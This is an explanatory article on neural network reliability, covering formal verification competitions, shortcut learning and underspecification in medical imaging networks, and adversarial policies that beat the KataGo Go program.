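Reluplex was named after ReLU and the simplex method, which solves systems of linear inequalities. During its search, it let units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repaired them one at a time, and split the problem into cases only when the repairs kept failing. Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property on all 42 networks they tried, averaging about 11 minutes each. They refuted the property about distant, slow intruders on 35 of 36 networks, averaging about 39 minutes each. The longest successful proof of any property took about 50 hours, and a few attempts never finished.

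A refutation gives engineers a concrete encounter in which the property fails, which they can then examine. The fault here is fairly mild, because a network that gives "clear of conflict" the worst score when the intruder is far away will issue a needless advisory to turn.

By 2025 the same questions had become easy for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 186 of them. These cover the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three tools answered every question within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. Some of the gain comes from faster computers. MathWorks now includes the task as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in the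 documentation of a commercial product.

### How large a network the tools can handle

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which the organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams, one of which withdrew, and used 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and used 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, or 94%.

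Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 questions. A team at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry, shows how much the splitting contributes. It runs one attack, computes straight-line bounds and then stops without splitting. It settled 1,551 questions, just under half the winner's total.

The largest network in either year was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million settings and 150,528 input values. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it, with 17 proofs and one refutation. Size may still be an obstacle, because the questions ranged from changes to a single pixel up to changes to the whole image, and changing one pixel leaves most units in a known state.

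Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One 2025 benchmark used two vision transformers (a more complicated design, related to the one behind chatbots) with fewer than 80,000 settings each. Its designers removed the images that were easy to prove robust or easy to attack. Each colour value could change by at most 1 step in 255. With 100 seconds allowed per case, α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of the 200 cases, and no tool did better. Large chatbots have billions of settings, so complete proofs about them are a long way off.

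### The right property, and the whole flight

Engineers can prove the wrong property. When Katz and colleagues checked the head-on property, they left out three networks. Those networks handle encounters in which the last advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in altitude for at least another minute, so "clear of conflict" may well be good advice even with an intruder dead ahead. VNN-COMP applies the property to all 45 networks, so some of its 47 refutations may reflect a property that does not fit the network. The ten properties together also cover only some encounters. For example, the head-on property does not apply when the intruder is 1,900 feet away.

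The proofs also concern one piece of advice at a time, while a drone receives new advice throughout an encounter. ARCH-COMP, another yearly competition, covers how the network and vehicle affect each other over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its test of VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS consists of nine networks, each with five layers of 20 units.

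In the test, the aircraft is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below it, and 25 seconds remain before their horizontal paths meet. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds. A tool starts from the whole range of positions, works out the advice, applies the equation of motion to find every position that is possible one second later, and repeats this ten times. For a descent speed v and an upward acceleration a, the equation is

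new gap = old gap − v + a/2.

The pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with the advice. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, tried a pilot who always picks the middle one and a pilot who always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. They agreed on every result:

| Starting descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
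| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 | Proved safe | Refuted |
| 25.5 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 | Refuted | Refuted |

No advice from the networks could have fully met the requirement in the bottom two rows. The strongest acceleration the model allows in a climb is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. If the pilot starts at 28.5 feet per second with the widest gap, 133 feet, and climbs that hard from the first second, the gap still shrinks to 109.9 feet and then to 97.5. At 25.5 feet per second, the gap also falls below 100 feet if it starts at its narrowest. The intruder is still at least 15 seconds away at that point, so a refutation does not mean a near miss. At 22.5 feet per second, a prompt, hard climb would have kept the gap above 100 feet. The outcome there depends on how the pilot carries out the advice, which a proof about a single network in isolation could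 not have revealed.

Even the proofs in the table cover only two fixed ways of responding, and a real pilot might mix them. The result can also depend as much on how the control loop is modeled as on the network. In another ARCH-COMP test, three tools proved that a controller acting 20 times a second keeps a pendulum within its limits. A fourth tool, immrax, which models controllers as acting continuously, found a violation. The controllers in this competition have at most a thousand units, and no tool has yet solved one of the problems, docking a spacecraft.

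### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits of a score, which matters when two scores are almost equal. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. Under their stricter 2026 rules, a counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if its input obeys the stated limits exactly and the network's output, recomputed in one fixed software environment, breaks the property with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computation. Some tools allow for rounding in their bounds. The team behind PyRAT, which came third in 2026, says the tool's proofs remain valid under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

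The verifier may also have bugs. One 2025 benchmark contained 50 properties, all deliberately built to be false, each with a well-hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18, which Kaulen and colleagues regard as likely bugs. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team designed the benchmark. A false proof is worse than a failed attack because people will stop looking for counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Until then, running two unrelated verifiers on the same property is an easy precaution.

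### Training for provability

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. ARCH-COMP includes two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the safety of the ordinary controller, which was trained on single points, and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of positions.

The usual measure for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a verifier proves the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy and at most as high as an AutoAttack score.

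Adversarial training alone does little for certified accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack left it with 41.99%, but a leading verifier could not prove a single one of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. Certified training therefore adds a term based on interval arithmetic:

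loss = (1 − α) × (loss on attacked images) + α × (loss computed from the interval bounds).

The second term penalises the network whenever its bounds are too loose to rule out a wrong answer, so training pushes it towards settings that are easy to verify. A higher α reduces clean accuracy. Lowering α improves certified accuracy up to a point, after which the proofs suddenly start to fail. Surprisingly, training with bounds tighter than plain intervals gives worse results, apparently because the loss becomes too jagged to minimise well.

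Melis and colleagues replaced the first term with one that uses an adversarially trained "teacher" network. It trains the new network to match the teacher's scores for the original images when given attacked versions of them. The table compares their results with those of networks that the 2026 VNN-COMP used as a hard benchmark.

| Images and budget | Source | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
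|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | VNN-COMP 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | VNN-COMP 2026 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | VNN-COMP 2026 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

A specialised design called SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 54.84% clean accuracy.

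At 8/255, the network of Melis and colleagues is almost 20 points less accurate on clean images than its teacher, but its robustness is known almost exactly. Its proven robust accuracy is 35.84% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%, so the true figure lies between the two. The teacher's could be anywhere from almost nothing to 41.99%. The top network on the RobustBench leaderboard has no such proof, but it is 40 points more accurate on clean images and scores about twice as high under AutoAttack at the same budget. It is probably the better choice for most uses. Giving up 40 points of clean accuracy for a proof makes sense only where a single undiscovered failure would be intolerable, and a classifier that misclassifies nearly half of clean images would hardly be fit for such a use.

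A verifier can fail to reach an answer even on networks trained to be easier to verify. For a wider version of the VNN-COMP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy is 60.28%, but the verifier still hadn't decided another 14.33% of the images after 1,000 seconds each, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%.

### Statistical guarantees for larger networks

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty in exchange for size. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and answers with the most common class. A slightly altered image produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so a large majority cannot flip. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made this exact. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common class has a probability of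 at least p, where p is above one half, then the answer stays the same for every change whose overall (Euclidean) size is below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and it works for a network of any size because it relies only on the network's outputs. But it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network on its own. The tester must estimate p by sampling, typically with 100,000 runs per image, and accept a small chance (often 0.1%) that the guarantee is wrong. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image-generating network to remove the noise before classifying.

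Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value by half its range, but if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each can move by only a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. The 71% is therefore not comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255, or even at 1/255.

RoMA, a method Levy and Katz published in 2021, estimates the share of random changes within the budget that would make the network confidently wrong. It runs the network on a sample of randomly altered copies of an input and records the highest score any wrong class receives on each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal curve, transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong score would exceed a chosen threshold. If the highest wrong scores average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a score above 0.5 is more than four standard deviations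 above the average and would occur about 3 times in 100,000 according to the curve. A sample of a thousand copies would probably contain no such score, so the estimate depends on the curve being accurate in its far tail, where there are no data to check it.

RoMA's estimate is an average-case claim, which can differ greatly from a worst-case one, as a result from VNN-COMP 2025 shows. NNV, a tool that includes a sampling-based method for larger networks, reported 190 of 200 image questions as verified and took first place on that benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. When the organisers rescored the results with a tolerance of one in a million for rounding, 19 of the 190 counted as wrong, and NNV's score on the benchmark dropped to zero. NNV had probably used the sampling method. If so, its estimates may still have been accurate, because nearly all random changes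 to those 19 images could be harmless even though a harmful one exists.

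## Medical imaging networks with equal test scores and different results in clinics

Five numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft, so engineers could specify what the ACAS Xu networks should advise and prove whether their outputs matched. But no one can specify all the pixel values that could result from photographing the same eye with another clinic's camera. Developers of medical imaging networks therefore test them on sample images, usually from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and hope that a good score will hold elsewhere.

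### Ten networks from one recipe

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Its makers had pretrained it on the everyday photographs of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on retinal photographs from the United States and India. D'Amour and colleagues ran the fine-tuning ten times with the same data and procedure, changing only the random starting point.

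Each of the ten networks was scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten AUCs were close together on the 3,712 images of the ordinary held-out test, but more scattered on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training. Smaller test sets give more scattered scores, but allowing for that, chance alone would produce such a large difference in scatter only about 0.7% of the time.

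Two of the ten networks also differed in calibration, which is how closely a network's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated network assigns each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, about 30 of them have it. The two networks' calibration was nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

A similar experiment with ten networks that classify skin conditions is less convincing. D'Amour and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied between networks more than chance would easily explain for type IV, which had 798 images (p = 0.03), but not for types II, III or V. With four such tests, there is roughly an 11% chance that at least one would give a result this unusual by luck. Type V had only 109 images, too few to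 tell us much about whether the networks differed.

The effect was much larger among 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on clean images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two of these networks could easily differ by five points. A network's score on clean images barely predicted its score on pixelated ones.

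### Why the held-out test could not tell them apart

Underspecification is the situation in which many different networks fit the training data and the held-out test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. A toy network with two settings shows how it comes about. Let the score for each eye be

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is a sign of disease in the retina and x₂ is some feature of the image that happens to accompany disease on the familiar cameras. In the training data, both clues are 1 for every diseased eye and 0 for every healthy one. Any settings with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then give the correct score for every image.

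The starting weights determine which of these settings training reaches. Because the two clues always agree, each training step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A network that starts at w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0 ends at 0.8 and 0.2, while one that starts at 0 and 0.6 ends at 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose a clinic buys a camera whose images never contain the second clue. The first network gives a diseased eye a score of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. If the cut-off is 0.5, the second network misses every diseased eye. The held-out test could not have detected this, even with a million more images from the familiar cameras, because the two networks give identical answers on those images.

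In this example the good network scores as well as the bad one, so a developer who can find it doesn't have to accept a lower test score. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that the same is often true of real networks. Sometimes, though, a network gets a higher held-out score through shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflect the doctor's opinion, which may rest on information that is not in the picture, so a network that ignores them scores worse. Retraining from another starting point would not remove this fault, because every network with a top score would share it.

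### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

A network can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut for predicting disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They used X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana only for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia on each test set.

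| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. The drops in Indiana were within the margin of error, which was wide because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

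The network trained on both hospitals (bottom row) scored 0.931 on the pooled test, yet it was hardly better than the single-hospital networks on either hospital alone. This happened because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. Most comparisons in the pooled test are therefore between a sick patient at Mount Sinai and a healthy one at NIH, and a network that can tell the hospitals apart can get those right without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ranked patients only by their hospital, which scored 0.861.

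A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The fact that the hospital is recognisable does not prove that the pneumonia network used it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also stresses. A further experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. As the hospital became more informative about pneumonia, the network did better on the pooled test from those two hospitals and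 worse in Indiana. With 5% of patients having pneumonia at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

Training and testing at a single hospital might not avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones every time, because the departments used different makes of scanner. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, so recognizing the department could help a network predict it. Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, so a network that has learned to find tubes could score well and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

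Newer designs can also rely on shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a large model that accepts text and images and was used to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the main concepts behind its answers was "wiring", meaning pacemaker leads and similar equipment, whose presence shows that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

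### Google's retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists when Google brought a retinopathy network to its clinics in 2018. Nurses had been sending photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, and results could take ten weeks. The network could in principle give an answer within ten minutes.

The system had already done well on Thai images in an earlier study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). But that study used 25,326 *gradable* photographs, meaning ones clear enough to judge, so it could not show how often a busy clinic would produce a photograph that the system would reject.

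For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics using Google's system for diabetic retinopathy screening. To protect accuracy, Google designed the system to reject images below a certain quality. It rejected more than a fifth of images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and blurs or dark patches could hide the parts of the eye that the system needed to assess. Slow internet connections caused further delays because each image had to be sent to a remote server. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only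 ten people in its first two hours.

Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some lost time retaking or editing it. Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the researchers changed the rules during the study. Eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

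The system's diagnoses were good. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening retinopathy, the network had a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it caught) of 91.4% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared) of 95.4%. The Thai specialists who checked every image as a precaution scored 84.8% and 95.5%.

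These figures exclude patients if the nurses could not photograph both eyes. They also come from a trial in which a specialist checked every answer, so they do not show what would have happened if clinics had relied on the network alone. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee add that the expected benefits, such as more patients keeping their referral appointments, were "implied but unproven", and that faster screening achieves little where patients cannot get treatment. The trade publication HIT Consultant later reported that the system had supported more than 600,000 screenings and that Google was licensing it to partners in India and Thailand. But *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no published evidence on how the system has performed since it went on the market.

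### Outside tests in 2025 and 2026

The drop in performance when networks rank patients by chest X-rays from other hospitals seems to have shrunk. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports on networks trained on one large American collection and tested on two others. Their AUC fell by only 0.009 to 0.027, compared with 0.055 and 0.085 when Zech and colleagues trained networks on data from either NIH or Mount Sinai and tested them on the other. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different diseases and hospitals. Newer pretraining doesn't explain the improvement, since the network with the smallest drop was pretrained on ImageNet.

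Other tasks show less progress. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, AUC fell by an average of 12 points at outside sites. But Google's mammography network kept its advantage when it moved from old records to working clinics. It found more cancers than the first human reader, with statistically equivalent specificity, according to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*.

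A network can also keep a high AUC and still fail seriously, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a clinic has to pick a cut-off and act on it. If a new scanner raises every score, the order may stay the same while many healthy patients pass the cut-off. Something like this happened to a small pneumonia network described in *NeuroPlast*. It was trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, where its AUC was still 0.949 but it wrongly flagged about 41% of the healthy patients. Scores can also shift downwards. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the best network on one hospital's data detected 0.1% of the positive cases in another's. Across that study, measures that depend on a cut-off fell much more sharply than AUC, and the pair of hospitals affected the results more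 than the network's design did.

A hospital can often repair a bad cut-off by choosing a new one from its own labelled cases, but changing the cut-off doesn't repair a poor ranking.

In pathology, where networks are used to analyse microscope images of tissue, large pretrained networks still pick up the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them. Only one captured biological features more strongly than traces of the medical centre, such as its staining method, and then only slightly. When classifiers built on these networks mistook one cancer for another, the confused images tended to come from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later test of 20 networks, in which those with more training data were generally more robust but none was fully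 so. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the networks' internal signals did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites an experiment that erased most of the hospital's trace. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The review warns that such traces can also be linked to real differences between patients, such as the severity of their disease, so erasing them may discard useful information.

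The best evidence on products comes from London. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on the same 202,886 screening visits, none of which had been used to train them. Every system caught at least 95.8% of cases of the most advanced retinopathy, but the share of people with no visible retinopathy whom the systems flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. Images that a system could not assess counted as flagged, so some of this variation may come from refused photographs, as in Thailand. The companies also volunteered for the test. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25, including Google, and 17 did not take part.

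### Outside hospitals, stress tests and silent trials

External validation means testing a finished network on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It would have exposed the pneumonia shortcut, but many developers still skip it. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies used it.

Testing at one outside hospital gives limited evidence, because its patients may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the network. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition in reading chest X-rays, 80% of the internal test images in one task showed a curved spine, compared with 35% of the 79 external ones. The organisers therefore warn against attributing the difference in scores to the change of hospital alone.

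Another difficulty is that large pretrained networks may have already been trained on the "outside" images used to test them. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of networks that screen for tuberculosis, had to rule out one public collection as an independent test of a network called CheXficient, because CheXficient's documentation lists that collection among its training data. For the other pretrained networks in the audit, outsiders could not tell whether the training data included the test images.

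Underspecification further limits external validation, because a pass applies only to the particular network tested. If the developer retrains the network using the same procedure, the new version may have the same held-out score but do worse at the outside hospital, so the external test needs repeating.

Stress tests check a network for specific weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds: comparing accuracy between groups of patients, measuring accuracy on deliberately shifted data such as images from a new camera, and altering one feature of an image to see whether the network's answer changes. Developers should choose the tests and pass marks before they see any results, so that they can't keep only the tests the network happened to pass. They can also use the tests to choose among networks with equal held-out scores. But a stress test covers only a weakness somebody thought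 of. Among the 50 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy on one kind of image corruption was a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

In a silent trial, the network runs on new patients' images as they arrive, and the hospital records its outputs without showing them to anyone treating the patients. Researchers later compare the outputs with the diagnoses. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes such a trial in the British health service. The team used the trial to adjust the system's configuration and prepare its safety case.

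Silent trials test things that stored data cannot. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists whether the inputs arrive reliably, how often data are missing, and whether delays make the system impractical. A silent trial in Thailand would probably have revealed the rejected photographs and the slow connections, but not the nurses' frustration or the extra journeys, because nobody would have acted on the results. Testing whether doctors work better with the network's advice requires a trial in which they see it. The way silent trials are run also varies widely, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that no formal guidance exists on how to run one in healthcare.

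### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

All these methods need correct diagnoses for the new patients, which are slow and expensive to obtain. Images without diagnoses are plentiful, so estimating accuracy from them alone is appealing.

Without assumptions, it is impossible to estimate a network's accuracy reliably from only the images and its outputs. Suppose a network examines 1,000 new images and flags 100. If exactly those 100 patients are ill, the network is 100% accurate. If those 100 are healthy and 100 of the others are ill, it is 80% accurate and has missed every case. The images and outputs are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only them must give the same estimate in both and be wrong in at least one.

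An estimate has to rule out one of these worlds by assuming something about how the data changed. One common assumption is that the mix of images has changed but that any given image is as likely to indicate disease as before. A developer can then reweight the old labelled images to resemble the new mix:

new accuracy = average over old images of [ p_new(x) / p_old(x) × (1 if the network is right on x, otherwise 0) ].

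Here p_new(x) and p_old(x) measure how common images like x are in the new and old data. Reweighting fails for a new camera if no old image resembles the new ones, because there are then no relevant old images to give more weight.

Another assumption is that the disease has become more or less common but looks the same as before. Take a network with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and suppose it flags 27% of patients at a new hospital. If a share π of them are ill, then

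0.27 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π),

so π is 10%, and accuracy is 81%. But perhaps only 1% are ill, and the new scanner has reduced specificity to 73.6%. The network would still flag 27%, and its accuracy would be about 74%. The flagged share cannot settle which explanation is right. At Mount Sinai and NIH, the frequency of pneumonia, the patients' ages, the scanners and the rules for labelling all differed at once, so neither assumption would have been safe.

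Some methods use the network's own confidence instead. If its probabilities are well calibrated, their average gives its expected accuracy. This assumes the network stays well calibrated in the new setting, but the two retinal networks whose calibration matched on four cameras differed in calibration on the fifth.

Disagreement between retrained networks gives firmer evidence of error, and measuring it requires no labels. When two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half the rate at which they disagree. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of their ImageNet classifiers disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in unusual settings, which implies an average error rate of at least about 25.5%. The actual rate was 74.1%, because the networks often made the same mistake. A low disagreement rate therefore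 doesn't show that networks are accurate.

Heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the answer might also serve as a warning. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared a summary measure of such maps between NIH and an outside collection. The median barely changed across all findings combined but fell noticeably for five of the six individually, so a hospital that monitored only the overall figure would have missed those drops.

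Labelling some local images is usually safer than relying on any of these estimates. If a network is right on 90% of 300 randomly chosen patients, its true accuracy at that hospital is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of 90%. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends only on patients who have the disease. If 1% of patients have it, 300 images will contain about three cases, and finding 100 cases will take around 10,000 images.

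## A superhuman Go program that a weak opponent can beat

In the board game Go, the rules settle who won, whereas a clinic may wait months to learn whether a network's diagnosis was right. A Go program can therefore play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. The best programs have become far stronger than any person this way. Yet in 2022 researchers trained an opponent that played like a beginner but beat one of these programs almost every time.

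### How KataGo became so strong

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo is a free Go program by David Wu. Given a position, its deep network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program also searches before each move, exploring promising moves and replies and using the network to judge the resulting positions. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so training the network to imitate the search results makes it stronger, and a stronger network improves later searches. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019)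 reports that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, an earlier superhuman program, after 19 days of self-play on fewer than 30 graphics chips.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than 128 search visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimated its rating to be more than 600 points above the top human player's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

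### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is a way of playing designed to make a particular opponent play badly. To find one, Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

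The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, then passing too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost every game.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got a much more serious result. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

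To win, the attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it all at once. For most of this time KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the stones inside it. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In a comment on the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu pointed out that editing the position to break the ring often removes the misjudgement, even when the other tactical features stay the same.

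The attacker is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after playing over 2,300 games on a public server. It was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games, then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a human professional almost unbeatable. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

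### Three attempts to remove the flaw

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Go has no perturbation budget, since the attacker only makes legal moves, so they needed other definitions of robustness. Under one definition, a program is robust if no opponent can make it lose through blunders that a reasonably skilled person would avoid. Another measures how much computing it takes to train an opponent that beats the program. Anyone with a copy of the program can win half their games against it by playing the copy's moves, so an attack is only interesting if it takes much less computing to train than the program did.

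Wu began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions with rings, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker about 94% of the time even without search. But when Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

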